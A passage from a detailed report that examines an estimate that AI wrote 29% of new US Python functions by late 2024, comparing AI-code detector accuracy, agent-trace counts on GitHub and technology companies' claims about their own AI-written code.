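Daniotti and colleagues measured the detector's accuracy on functions from the same collection as its training examples. The code on GitHub is more varied, and includes functions people wrote years after 2018 and functions a person and an AI wrote together. This mismatch between a model's training data and the data it is applied to, called distribution shift, can change the detector's error rates, which would make the 29% estimate too high or too low.

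### Independent tests on unfamiliar code

*AICD Bench* has 2 million code samples in nine programming languages, including AI code from 77 models. In one experiment, its developers trained several detectors on Python, Java and C++ solutions to algorithmic problems like those set in programming contests. They then tested the detectors on a million samples that also included other languages, research code and general-purpose software.

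The detectors were scored by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1. For AI-written code, F1 is high only if a detector finds most of the AI samples and most of its flags are right. Macro F1 averages that score with the F1 for human code. The detectors averaged 0.63 when both the language and the kind of code were familiar, 0.42 when the language was unfamiliar, and 0.20 on research code or general-purpose software in a familiar language. Over the whole test, a detector built on CodeBERT, the model behind GPTSniffer, scored 0.29, while random guessing would have scored 0.46.

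All the detectors wrongly flagged some of the same human-written samples, but no AI-written sample got past every detector. The benchmark's developers reviewed those human-written samples, found nothing consistently AI-like about them, and concluded that they fell outside the range of human styles in the training data.

The GitHub detector had an easier task because Daniotti and colleagues drew most of their human-written examples at random from GitHub. The training set should therefore contain some research scripts, web applications and coursework.

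In *Droid*, Orel, Paul and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment closer to this situation. They collected more than a million samples, with AI code from 43 models, and trained one detector only on general-purpose code, most of it from GitHub. It had an F1 score of 0.99 on other general-purpose code, 0.76 on research and data science code, and 0.54 on contest solutions. The 0.99 may overstate the detector's performance, because the training and test code came from the same collection.

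Orel and colleagues also tested existing detectors without retraining them, and most did badly outside the languages and kinds of code they were built for. GPTSniffer scored 0.38 on Python. After retraining on the Droid data, it scored 0.95, and the share of human-written samples it wrongly flagged fell from 35% to 3%. The training examples therefore matter more than the detector's design.

Tests of GraphCodeBERT, the model the GitHub detector is built on, show the same pattern. In *LLMSniffer*, Dihan and Muhtasim (2026) trained a GraphCodeBERT detector on 1,278 Python solutions to problems from the contest site CodeChef, half written by people and half by AI. It classified 94.65% of another 318 solutions correctly. On the GPTSniffer benchmark, where the test code comes from a different source than the training code, accuracy was 78%. A version with a linear layer on top, like the GitHub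 detector's, scored 70% on that benchmark, no better than the older CodeBERT design. Dihan and Muhtasim had also removed the comments from the code for the 78% version, so it isn't clear which change raised the accuracy.

GraphCodeBERT may handle changes in code somewhat better than its predecessor, CodeBERT. In one test in *Understanding and Mitigating Representation Drift of Code Models under Software Distribution Shifts* (2026), its accuracy fell by 6.4% when the code changed, compared with 12.1% for CodeBERT. But the test didn't involve AI detection, and GraphCodeBERT didn't do better on every task or with every kind of change.

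Even a detector designed to handle unfamiliar code loses accuracy on it. Chauhan and Nur (2026), in *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, trained a detector to ignore features specific to one AI model, but its macro F1 dropped from 0.993 in validation to 0.845 on new languages and kinds of code.

The worst result for a detector of this type comes from Djire (2026), in *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life*. Djire tested GPTSniffer on 18 human-written programs and 126 AI-written ones from seven tools. It labelled practically all of them as AI, including every human-written program. Djire argues that detectors expire as AI models change. His data don't show this very well, since the failure was on human code and the seven tools include ChatGPT, which GPTSniffer was built to recognise. A mismatch between GPTSniffer's training examples and these programs seems a likelier cause. With 18 human programs,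 the test can show that a detector fails badly but can't give a precise error rate.

### Functions with two authors

Every AI example in the GitHub detector's training set is unedited output from a language model. Many real functions combine work by a person and an AI, and two tests suggest that the detector's mistakes on these functions depend on how the work was divided.

In another *AICD Bench* experiment, detectors sorted code into four groups: human, AI, hybrid, and AI code made to look human. The best detector labelled 58% of the hybrid samples as fully AI-written and 2% as human. Most of its errors on hybrid code involved human programs that a language model had rewritten. A detector with only two labels, like the one in the GitHub study, would probably label most such rewrites as AI.

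Detection is much less accurate when AI works on only part of a file. In *From Tokens to Files*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) made their AI examples from descriptions of human code, much as Daniotti and colleagues did, but used whole files. Of the existing detector designs they trained on this data, the best had an AUC of about 0.95 on files that AI had written from scratch, close to the GitHub detector's 0.96. Its AUC fell to 0.65 on files where AI had reworked passages in place, and to 0.57, hardly better than guessing, on files where AI had filled in gaps.

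Xu and colleagues give two reasons for the drop. A short AI passage is hard to detect among the human lines around it, and an AI that can see the surrounding code copies its names and layout. The first problem is smaller in the GitHub study, which classifies single functions and leaves out those with few changed lines. The second remains because Copilot reads the file the programmer is working on, so a whole function from Copilot may look more like the human code around it than the training examples did. If so, the detector misses more than one in 20 Copilot functions, though nobody has published a measurement of this for the GitHub detector.

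### Human code from 2018

Nearly all the human examples date from 2018, so the detector may have partly learned to distinguish old Python from new. A function from that year may use an older way of inserting values into text, or the print statement from Python 2, which lost official support in January 2020. Chatbots rarely use either, but by 2024 most people had stopped using them too. The newer human examples from HumanEval are probably too few to remove this problem.

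Style can also change in ways that are harder to notice. In *Whitespaces Don't Lie*, Nirob, Ehsan and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on 500,000 samples and tested them on another 100,000. A detector that used simple measurements of the code did as well as one based on CodeBERT, and its most useful clues included indentation and the proportion of blank lines. People can change both without AI. Black, a formatting program first released in 2018, rewrites the spacing and line breaks of Python code to one standard. If the GitHub detector relies on similar clues, a human-run project could look more AI-written as soon as it adopts Black.

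Programmers may also pick up habits from AI. Someone who reads ChatGPT's code every day may start to write longer descriptions and check for more errors, even when typing every line by hand. This would raise the false positive rate during the same years that AI use was growing, making the false positives hard to separate from real AI use. Developers can also tell a chatbot to skip the comments and match their own style, which would cause the detector to miss more AI-written functions.

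Daniotti and colleagues' use of old examples is still reasonable, because the labels are clean even though the code is dated. Newer examples are harder to label reliably. Orel and colleagues included human code from after coding assistants became popular, and acknowledge that AI may have helped to write some of it. To limit the effect of any mislabeling, they retrained their detector without the samples it had been least sure about.

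Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Code in the Wild*, looked for AI-written code in the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects from 2022 to 2025, but the human code in their evaluation set is much older, from 2008 to 2010. They also didn't pair the human and AI samples by task. As a result, web and application development makes up 56% of the AI samples but only 26% of the human ones, so a detector trained on such data could score well partly by recognising web code. The GitHub study avoids this problem by pairing its examples, and its gap in age is smaller.

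### AI code from a few OpenAI models

According to the preprint, the AI examples came only from OpenAI models, and code from some other companies' models is easier to mistake for human work. In a third *AICD Bench* experiment, a detector named the family of models behind each sample or labeled it as human. It labeled as human fewer than 1% of the OpenAI samples, 8% of those from Google's Gemini models, 15% of DeepSeek's, and 48% of those from StarCoder, a family of models for programming.

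The benchmark's developers suggest that StarCoder's code looks human because the models were trained mostly on public code written by humans, and some of them only continue a text, with no further training as assistants. The same was largely true of Codex, the model in the first version of Copilot. This evidence is indirect, but it suggests that the GitHub detector may miss much of the code that Copilot wrote in 2021 and 2022.

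### What other error rates would do to the 29%

All these problems affect the AI share through the two error rates in the correction formula. The first row of the table uses the error rates from the earlier worked example, which give flagged rates of 31.1% for the end of 2024 and 9.5% for 2022. The other rows, which keep these flagged rates but change the error rates, are illustrations and not estimates by Daniotti and colleagues.

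| False positive rate | True positive rate | AI share, end of 2024 | AI share, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 29.0% | 5.0% |
| 2% | 95% | 31.3% | 8.1% |
| 8% | 95% | 26.6% | 1.7% |
| 10% | 95% | 24.8% | −0.6% |
| 5% | 80% | 34.8% | 6.0% |
| 10% | 80% | 30.1% | −0.7% |

If the detector wrongly flags 10% of human-written functions instead of 5%, the estimated AI share for 2024 drops to (0.311 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10), or about 25%. If it catches only 80% of AI-written functions instead of 95%, the estimate rises to (0.311 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or about 35%. If both errors occur, they nearly cancel out, and the estimate is about 30%.

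False positive rates like these are realistic. The retrained GPTSniffer wrongly flagged 3% of the human samples in Droid. The best detector in the four-way *AICD Bench* experiment labelled 7% of human samples as fully AI-written and another 15% as hybrid. A true positive rate of 80% for all AI code is a more pessimistic assumption. Suppose two-thirds of AI code came from OpenAI's models and the detector caught 95% of it, along with 80% of the code from other models. The overall true positive rate would then be 90%, and the AI share would be about 31%.

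The 5% figure for 2022 is far more sensitive to the false positive rate, because half of the flags would be false alarms. At a false positive rate of 8%, the AI share is (0.095 − 0.08) / (0.95 − 0.08), or about 2%. At 10%, the share is negative, because false alarms alone would produce more flags than the detector raised. It is reasonable to conclude that AI wrote a small part of new Python functions in 2022, but distinguishing 2% from 5% would require a precise false positive rate for that year.

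Claims about how many times the AI share multiplied are equally fragile. If the false positive rate was 5% in both years, the share grew nearly sixfold between 2022 and the end of 2024. If it was 8% in both years, the share grew about 15-fold. The rise in percentage points is 24 in the first case and 25 in the second. "Up by about 24 percentage points" is therefore a much safer description than "up sixfold", as long as the false positive rate stayed about the same between the two years.

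### How much error the study's own data allow

The best evidence against a large error is the preprint's AI share of 0% for 2020, when people wrote practically all the code on GitHub. Nearly all the detector's flags that year were therefore false alarms, which makes 2020 a test of the false positive rate on real projects. If the researchers had assumed a rate of 5% and the true rate had been 8%, the formula would have given an AI share of about 3% for 2020. With a detector that wrongly flagged 35% of human code, as the original GPTSniffer did in the Droid tests, it would have given 33%, so the 2020 result rules out a failure on that scale.

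Xu and colleagues found something similar with their own detector. They set it to flag 1% of the human-written files in their data, then ran it on 19,445 files from projects created before 2022. It flagged between 0.55% and 0.81% of them. So a detector trained on AI code written from descriptions doesn't necessarily raise more false alarms on ordinary projects.

Neither result is strong evidence about human code from 2024. 2020 is only two years after 2018, and most changes in style since 2018, including any habits people have picked up from chatbots, came after 2020.

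In this later period, the AI share jumps suddenly after major AI releases. Gradual changes in human style can't explain these jumps, so they are evidence that the detector is picking up AI-written code. They are weaker evidence about the exact share. If the detector caught 80% of AI-written functions instead of 95%, the jumps would still appear on the same dates but be too small. The jumps also don't rule out a slow rise in false alarms.

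A rough calculation shows how large this hidden part might be. If AI wrote none of the code before the middle of 2022, and changes in human style caused the whole increase in the flagged rate from 5% in mid-2020 to 9.5% in mid-2022, then the false positive rate rose by 2.25 percentage points a year. At the same pace it would have reached about 15% by the end of 2024, and a flagged rate of 31.1% would mean an AI share of about 20%. This overstates the earlier change in human style, because some developers were already using Copilot in 2021, but human style could have changed faster once ChatGPT was popular. Even so, the AI share for 2024 would be as low as 10% only if human style had changed much more than this calculation assumes.

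Another problem is that the AI examples came from a small number of models, so the authors also tested the detector on newer ones. It still worked on code from other companies' models but was somewhat less accurate, which suggests that it misses more of their code. If missed AI code is the main error, the 29% is too low. *Data from* includes the detector's scores on this code, so other researchers can work out how much it missed. These tests don't show how often the detector flags modern human code as AI-written. Like the test on real ChatGPT conversations, they also used AI code that nobody had edited.

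A direct test would need functions from 2024 or later whose authorship is certain, for example from programmers who record their screens while working, some with AI tools and some without. Such code is scarce. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026), which applied several detectors to projects from 2021 to 2025, lists this scarcity as a major challenge. Until someone collects such code, 20% to 35% is a reasonable estimate of the AI share at the end of 2024. This range comes from the rough calculations above and is not a statistical confidence interval. Comparisons between countries are more uncertain because the detector's error rates may differ by country.

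## What do other ways of measuring public code show?

The 29% figure comes from a single detector, so it helps to compare it with results from other methods. Researchers mainly detect AI's contribution to public code either by judging the code's style, as Daniotti and colleagues did, or by looking for agent traces, the visible signs that coding agents leave in a project. Most of the figures from 2026 are based on traces. They range from under 1% to over 70%, mainly because researchers counted different things in different projects.

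### What coding agents leave behind

Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories for four kinds of trace:

- Some agents make commits from an account of their own.
- Some add a line to the commit message, for example to name the agent as a co-author.
- An agent called Aider adds its name to the developer's name on the commit.
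- Others leave only a file with settings or instructions for the agent.

Searching for only one kind of trace can miss most of an agent's work. In a snapshot from October 2025, Khosravani and Mockus found 850,157 commits involving Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Searching only for its account would have found 28,154 of them (3.3%). Results also depend on whether researchers search commits or pull requests. OpenAI's agent Codex opened more pull requests than any other agent but appeared in almost no commits. For Claude Code the pattern was reversed, and a count of pull requests would miss 79% of the projects whose commits show its use.

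Even a thorough search gives only a minimum for how often people use agents. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) point out that developers can turn off Claude Code's co-author line, and that some agents never add one. Other developers let an agent change the files, then check the result and make the commit themselves. Code that a programmer pastes from a chatbot or accepts from Copilot inside an editor usually leaves no trace.

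Traces therefore reveal almost nothing about AI use in the years that the *Science* study covers. Khosravani and Mockus found about 75,000 commits with agent traces in December 2024, a tiny fraction of all public commits. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests in open-source AI research projects and found no traces in the first quarter of 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT came out. By the second quarter of 2026, 17% of pull requests in these projects had traces. The absence of traces in early 2024 does not mean that AI researchers wrote all their code by hand then.

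Counting the traces that AI agents leave can overstate AI's share of the code. If an agent writes 10 lines of a commit and a person writes 90, the whole commit may count as AI-assisted. A project may also contain a settings file left over from an agent that someone tried once.

### Projects with agent traces

Robbes and colleagues searched 128,018 GitHub projects for traces of dozens of coding agents. On 21 February 2026, they estimated that 22.20% to 28.66% of the projects had adopted an agent. Each project had at least 10 stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark or "like"), 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code. The researchers left out copies of other projects and those with no recent activity.

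The lower figure, 22.20%, counts the 28,418 projects with visible traces of agents. The researchers found agent files, or instructions to keep such files out of the repository, in 15,467 of these projects. The other 12,951 had no such files but had commits with agent traces.

The higher figure also includes an estimate of projects that use agents without leaving traces in their commits. Only 61.03% of projects with agent files had such traces. If the same is true of projects without agent files, the 12,951 identified by their traces are only 61.03% of the real number, which would be about 21,220. Adding the 15,467 projects with agent files gives 36,687 projects, or 28.66%. Robbes and colleagues call this a very rough approximation, since there is no way to check how projects without agent files behave.

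The same team had estimated 15% to 19% for mid-October 2025 in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026). Later runs on the older projects gave 26% to 33% in early April 2026 and 32% to 38% at the end of May, so the estimate roughly doubled in seven and a half months. Part of that rise comes from the method, because a project with one marked commit since January 2025 keeps counting even if its developers never use an agent again.

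In the follow-up paper *Agentic Very Much!*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to 12,794 projects started after 29 August 2025. They estimated adoption at 71.83% to 76.15%, more than twice the rate in older projects at the time.

This probably overstates adoption among new projects in general. To enter the sample, a project had to reach 100 commits within about seven months, which is easier with an agent. A student who makes 30 commits by hand over a term is left out, but might have passed 100 in a few weeks with an agent. Robbes and colleagues acknowledge this possible bias. Many of the new projects were also tools for AI agents, and people who build such tools are unusually likely to use agents themselves.

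### The share of commits in those projects

The share of commits with agent traces is much lower than the share of projects with them. Among projects with at least one such commit, the median share of commits with traces in April 2026 was about 10% for older projects, counting from the date each project adopted an agent, and close to 30% for new ones. In a quarter of the new projects, the share was around 75% or more.

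A rough calculation gives an idea of the share of commits with agent traces across all projects. Suppose 30 of 100 equally active older projects visibly use agents, and 10% of the commits in each of those 30 have traces. Then 3% of all commits in the 100 projects have traces. If 72 of 100 equally active new projects use agents, and 30% of the commits in each of those 72 have traces, the share is about 22%. The true averages could be quite different, because a few projects with very heavy use can raise an average well above the median.

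The follow-up also gives a figure of 41.2% for "pervasive" use, meaning that more than a fifth of a project's commits have traces. The paper's text applies this figure to all the newest projects, but the underlying table covers only projects with agent files. Among all the newest projects, the proportion works out to roughly a quarter.

Robbes and colleagues suspect that they missed a good deal of agent use. The median commit without agent traces added 10 lines in older projects and 29 in new ones, close to the 30 lines of a typical agent-assisted commit in the older projects. The researchers think many of the unmarked commits in new projects are agent work, because they don't believe that people suddenly started writing three times as much per commit. Their explanation seems likely, though young projects may also have larger commits because their developers are building things from scratch.

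### Why some counts are so low

In July 2026 the software analyst firm RedMonk published a much lower figure in *Who's Writing Open Source Code?* The report examined about 24,000 commits from the first half of the year in 15 widely used projects, five each with small, medium and large groups of contributors. Fewer than 1% of the commits had an AI agent as author or named an AI tool as co-author. RedMonk presents this as a minimum and warns that its selection favoured projects in C, an older language common in operating systems and other basic software. Two projects accounted for 73% of the commits that credited AI, and almost half the projects had none.

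A wider scan of 5,682 GitHub repositories found AI markers on 4.13% of commits in the same six months, against 0.54% in RedMonk's 15 projects. These repositories hold the packages that other software depends on most, in 16 collections for different languages and systems. The scan also looked for more kinds of marker than RedMonk did, but the share was still 3.57% with RedMonk's two markers alone, so most of the gap comes from the choice of projects.

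The monthly share in the wider set rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. Use was very uneven here too. Only 687 of the 3,533 repositories with any commits that year had at least one marked commit, and ten repositories accounted for 41% of the marked commits. For Python packages, the share over the whole year was 2.57%, slightly below the average for the set.

These are mature projects that a lot of other software depends on, so their maintainers have good reason to be careful about new code. Much of the work is also maintenance, which produces many small commits.

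### The estimate that Claude Code writes 4% of commits

Another common figure is that Claude Code writes 4% of all public commits on GitHub. O'Laughlin, Eliahou Ontiveros and Nanos (2026) of SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI and computer chips, gave this estimate on 5 February 2026 in *Claude Code is the Inflection Point*. They also forecast that the share would pass 20% of daily commits by the end of the year. Anthropic has repeated the 4% figure, but according to Amplifying, a group that tracks coding agents, it cites SemiAnalysis, so this is not a separate confirmation.

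A later count gave a similar figure. AI Focus' *damn claude, that's a lot of commits* (2026) reported 57.8 million public commits in the week of 16 March 2026. Claude Code accounted for 2.6 million of them, or 4.5%, up from 0.7% in the last week of September 2025. All AI coding tools together accounted for roughly 5%.

This figure is hard to update. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) gives 3.8 million Claude Code commits for the week of 23 November 2026, but no total for GitHub. Dividing by the March total would give 6.6%, which is probably too high if the total has kept growing. Amplifying's counts are also unstable. A month earlier, its *Agent Trends* (2026) showed 11.5 million Claude Code commits in a week, which would be 20% of the March total. Commits are unlikely to have really fallen by two-thirds, because Claude Code's pull requests rose over the same month. The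 November data also show only nine pull requests in a week from Google's agent Jules, down from 27,021 in October, which looks like a counting error. These numbers aren't enough to determine whether the SemiAnalysis forecast was right.

The total number of commits is also uncertain. Daring Fireball's *Commits on GitHub Are Up 14× Year-Over-Year* (2026) quotes GitHub's chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle, as saying there were 275 million commits a week in early April 2026, almost five times the AI Focus total from three weeks before. The two sources must be counting differently. Daigle's figure for all of 2025 was 1 billion, while the AI Focus count for September 2025 would come to 1.4 billion over a year from public commits alone, so private repositories may not fully explain the gap. Claude Code's 2.6 million marked commits would be about 1% of Daigle's weekly total.

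### Pull requests

AI agents leave traces on a larger share of pull requests than of commits. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) tracked 1 million repositories and found that the share with an agent as co-author rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026.

The most recent figure is from Amplifying, which found an agent trace in 17.8% of 1,990 public pull requests sampled in late November 2026. Nearly all the traces were from Claude Code. Amplifying's figure for late September was 32.5%. Random variation in a sample of 1,990 would usually be within two percentage points, so chance doesn't explain the drop. However, the November sample came from two short periods, so a burst of activity from automated accounts could have distorted it. Until the reason for the drop is known, this source supports only a rough estimate of between a sixth and a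 third. GitHub's own figure for the autumn is higher, at over 40%, perhaps because the company can identify agent work that leaves no public trace.

### Other detectors on real projects

Wang and colleagues' study of popular GitHub projects is closer in method to the *Science* paper because it also used a style detector. The share of changed files flagged by the detector ranged from 25.42% for Java to 45.43% for TypeScript. For the group of languages that includes Python and JavaScript, the rate was nearly 38% in the second quarter of 2025.

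The detector isn't accurate enough to support treating that 38% as a continuation of the 29%. It classified 71.8% of test files correctly and caught 72.2% of the AI-written ones. The test set had equal numbers of human and AI files, so the detector must have wrongly flagged about 28.6% of the human ones. Correcting the 38% for these rates gives an AI share of (0.38 − 0.286) / (0.722 − 0.286), or about 22%, and the same correction gives a negative share for Java.

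The changes over time are also hard to believe. For languages such as Java and C++, the share flagged as AI-written peaked in the third quarter of 2022, before ChatGPT launched, and fell to about 19% in early 2023, just after the launch. AI use almost certainly didn't fall then. The curve in the *Science* study, by contrast, rises when major AI tools come out.

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, searched for comments in which programmers credit an AI tool, such as "generated by ChatGPT". After filtering out comments that mentioned AI for other reasons, they had 19,816 files from 12,749 commits. These files are useful for comparing AI and human code, but not for estimating how much code is AI-written, because the researchers selected files with these comments and most people who paste code from a chatbot probably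 don't add one.

### How under 1% and over 70% can both be right

The table shows what each figure measures. The last column shows whether the figure would probably be too high or too low as a measure of AI use in that group of projects.

| Source | What it counts | Date | Result | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniotti and colleagues | New or largely rewritten Python functions by US developers | End of 2024 | 29% | Either direction |
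| Wang and colleagues | Changed files in 1,000 popular projects, Python and similar languages | April to June 2025 | Nearly 38% | Too high |
| Robbes and colleagues | 128,018 established projects | February 2026 | 22–29% | Too low |
| Robbes and colleagues | 12,794 new, active projects | April 2026 | 72–76% | Too low for these projects, too high for new projects in general |
| RedMonk | Commits in 15 widely used projects | January to June 2026 | Under 1% | Too low |
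| Wider scan of package repositories | Commits in 5,682 repositories | January to June 2026 | 4.13% | Too low |
| AI Focus | All public commits | March 2026 | About 5% | Too low |
| AI World | Pull requests in 1 million repositories | May 2026 | 10% | Too low |
| Amplifying | 1,990 recent public pull requests | November 2026 | 17.8% | Too low, and unstable |

Measured agent use can differ greatly depending on whether a study counts projects or commits. If 100 projects have 1,000 commits each, and 72 of those projects have one commit with an agent trace, then 72% of the projects have used an agent, but only 0.07% of the commits involved one. Real projects are less extreme, but the share of projects will usually be higher than the share of commits.

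The choice of projects also widens the gap. RedMonk picked established software, much of it in C, while the follow-up by Robbes and colleagues covered young projects, many of them about AI. People can quote the 72% to argue that AI has taken over programming, or RedMonk's number to argue that it hasn't, but neither number describes GitHub as a whole.

### What this means for the 29%

There are too few traces from 2024 to confirm or refute the 29%. The growth in traces since then doesn't necessarily mean that the AI share has grown. For example, a developer might get half her functions from ChatGPT in 2024 and half from Claude Code in 2026. Her AI share would be 50% in both years, but the share of her work with agent traces would rise from zero to about half.

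Some of the growth in traces comes from how tools mark commits. The share of marked commits in the package repositories jumped in February and March 2026, almost entirely because of the co-author lines that Claude Code adds by default. Cursor, an AI code editor, left almost no traces in commits before February 2026 and then began to mark about a million a month, according to Amplifying. Many of its users had been writing code with AI long before that.

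Still, AI's share of new Python functions in the United States is probably well above 29% by now. The study counts new functions, which make up most of a project started in 2026, while an old project that mostly gets small fixes adds few. The new projects in the follow-up are therefore a better guide to AI's share of new functions than RedMonk's 15, even though they overrepresent agent users. Agent-assisted commits are also larger. In the February data from Robbes and colleagues, the median one added 31 lines, against 11 for a commit without traces of an agent. If 5% of commits have traces and these medians are typical, agent-assisted commits supply about 13% of the added lines.

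Unmarked agent work would add to this. Public commits per week more than doubled between September 2025 and March 2026 in the AI Focus data, an increase of about 30 million. Marked Claude Code commits account for only 8% of that increase. New users and ordinary automation must account for part of the rest, but unmarked agents very likely account for some of it too. An updated figure would require a style detector with known error rates on both human and AI-written code from 2026.

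## How does 29% compare with what technology companies say about their own code?

Daniotti and colleagues call their US estimate "remarkably similar" to the rates claimed at Microsoft and Amazon. They take this as a sign that 29%, their figure for Python functions in public projects, may also hold for other code. Their later estimate of what AI coding is worth depends on this, because it treats 29% as the AI share of all US code. However, the company figures have different units and dates, and the source cited for Amazon gives no such figure.

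### The figures behind the comparison

For Amazon, the paper cites a *New York Times* article from May 2025 about programmers who say their jobs have begun to resemble warehouse work. The text, which the blogger apicciano (2025) reposted in *At Amazon, coder jobs have begun to resemble warehouse work!*, doesn't give the share of Amazon's code that comes from AI. It gives such a percentage only for Google, whose spokesperson said that AI suggests, and developers accept, more than 30% of the company's code. The figure for Amazon is the equivalent of 4,500 "developer-years" saved on upgrading old software. R&D World reports that Amazon's AI agents moved 30,000 Java applications to newer versions, for a claimed saving of $260 million a year. These Amazon figures can't be converted into a share of code.

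The preprint correctly named Google instead of Amazon and linked to the same article. The authors may have changed the name during revision because the article's title mentions only Amazon.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, gave the company's figure in a conversation with Mark Zuckerberg at a Meta conference on 29 April 2025. According to *Microsoft CEO Nadella* (Crouse, 2025), he put AI's contribution at "maybe 20%, 30% of the code that is inside of our repos today", and added that some projects were probably all written by software. The Verge's *Up to 30 percent of some Microsoft code is now written* has him saying "in some of our projects" instead of "and some of our projects", which may mean the range covers only certain projects rather than all of Microsoft's code. The Verge also said it wasn't clear how Microsoft measured the figure.

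Nadella probably meant new code, which is how Shibu (2025) and Axios' *AI agents will do the grunt work of coding* (2025) interpret his statement. Taken literally, the statement covers all of Microsoft's code, old and new. If that code had grown by 15% a year for three years, about a third of it would be less than three years old, and AI would have had to write nearly three-quarters of the code added in that time to account for 25% of the total.

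Nadella also said that the share varies by programming language. Shibu reports that Nadella called AI's Python "fantastic" and its C++ "not that great". If Microsoft's average across all languages was 25%, its share for Python was probably higher. Comparing only Python code might therefore have shown a gap between Microsoft and public projects on GitHub.

### How companies arrive at a percentage

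Some companies measure AI's share of their code in characters. In *AI in software engineering at Google*, Google Research divides the number of characters engineers accept from AI suggestions by the total of those characters and the ones they type by hand, excluding copied and pasted text. Other companies count the lines of code that engineers merge into the company's shared code. A company could also count commits that name an AI as co-author, the kind of trace researchers look for on GitHub. Some figures are executives' estimates.

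The choice can change the result a lot. For example, in one week an engineer might type 6,000 characters of code and accept 2,000 more from her editor's AI autocomplete, for a total of 200 lines. She also has a coding agent write 300 lines, which she checks, and she merges everything. The 500 lines go into 20 commits, three of which contain the agent's work and name it as co-author.

| Measure | Calculation | AI share |
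|---|---|---|
| Characters accepted from autocomplete | 2,000 of 8,000 | 25% |
| Merged lines written by the agent | 300 of 500 | 60% |
| Commits with an AI co-author | 3 of 20 | 15% |

All three percentages are correct, but they can move in opposite directions. If the engineer turned off autocomplete the next week and gave the agent more work, the first would fall to zero while the second rose.

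### Google's figures from 2022 to 2026

Google began publishing such figures when AI still wrote very little of its code. Google Research's *ML-Enhanced Code Completion Improves Developer Productivity*, from July 2022, reported a test with more than 10,000 Google developers. Single-line completions made up 2.6% of the code those developers added, and the average accepted suggestion was 21 characters long.

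In his October 2024 earnings remarks (Google, 2024), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI was generating "more than a quarter of all new code" at the company, which engineers then reviewed and accepted (TechRadar, *Alphabet CEO says more than a quarter of new code at Google*). By May 2025 the company's figure was more than 30%. In Google's *Cloud Next ‘26* (2026), published in April, Pichai put it at 75%, up from 50% the previous fall. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) still cited that figure on 21 October.

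Pichai didn't say in these statements whether the percentages were of characters, lines or something else. He probably wasn't using the character-based measure, because Google Research's chart shows that it had already reached about 50% in mid-2024, a few months before he said "more than a quarter". His calculation may have counted more of the company's code in the total.

Part of the rise to 75% may also come from a change in what Google counts. In 2022 its measure covered short completions. By April 2026 Pichai was describing engineers who direct groups of autonomous agents, and a measure built for autocomplete would miss most of that work. If the 75% includes code from agents, Google must have extended or replaced the measure, but it doesn't explain how in the announcement.

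### What Anthropic's 90% means

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In October he said this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. When his interviewer asked whether AI was writing 90% of all Anthropic's code, he replied that it was on many teams, but not uniformly. Many news reports left out that qualification.

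Ryan Greenblatt examined the claim that month in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, published by Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. He estimated that AI wrote about 90% of merged lines on a minority of teams, but more like 50% on average across the company. Greenblatt was an outsider and based his estimate on Amodei's statements and on private conversations with Anthropic employees.

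Greenblatt thought the figure would be closer to 90% if it included all code that was at all useful, such as scripts that someone runs once and never merges. If the engineer in the example above also had her agent write 500 lines of scripts that she ran once and deleted, AI would have written 800 of the week's 1,000 lines. Her AI share would rise from 60% to 80%, although the code she merged would be the same.

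He also asked Anthropic to publish a precise figure and say how it was measured. In January 2026 a spokesperson told Fortune that the share was between 70% and 90% company-wide, and about 90% for Claude Code's own code. That range is wide and still had no stated unit.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* later defined its measure as the share of lines merged into the company's production code, the code its products and systems run on. Claude, the company's AI model, wrote more than 80% of those lines in May 2026. According to a footnote, the figure of 90% or more that the company's leaders quote also includes scripts and experimental code. The footnote also describes the 80% as conservative, because the company's tracking misses some of Claude's work and because some of the lines not credited to Claude were generated by ordinary programs, not written by people.

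The two figures are still easy to confuse. The Decoder (2026) reported in its headline that Claude writes over 90% of Anthropic's code, but the article gave a figure of more than 80% for production code.

Even with a clear definition, the share is a poor measure of how much human work AI has replaced. Anthropic reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. At that rate, an engineer who merged 100 lines a day in 2024 would merge 800 in 2026. If Claude wrote 80% of them, 160 lines came from other sources, which is more than the engineer's whole daily output in 2024. The AI code would then mostly add to the earlier output rather than replace it. Greenblatt guessed that a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code.

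### Meta, OpenAI and Snap

Meta's figures are targets for particular groups of engineers. TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* describes internal documents in which Meta aimed for agents to assist with 55% of code changes in certain groups by the end of 2025. For the first half of 2026, Meta expected 65% of the engineers on some teams to use AI for more than 75% of the code they committed.

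Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) says that Meta was aiming for levels similar to Google's by the middle of the year. But Meta could meet this target with a much lower share of AI-written code. If 65% of engineers wrote just over 75% of their code with AI, the rest used none, and everyone produced the same amount, AI's share would be about 49%, and only on the teams with that target.

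Fortune's figure of 100% for OpenAI comes from an employee who posts online as roon and was describing their own work. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, also said that AI wrote all of his code. These accounts show that some engineers at AI companies had stopped writing code by hand by January 2026, but they aren't company-wide averages. The spokesperson's figure for Anthropic as a whole was 70% to 90%.

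The table lists the main company-wide claims by date. It includes Snap, the company behind Snapchat, because Snap gave a figure for its new code in the same month that Google gave its 75% figure.

| Company | Date | What the figure describes | AI share |
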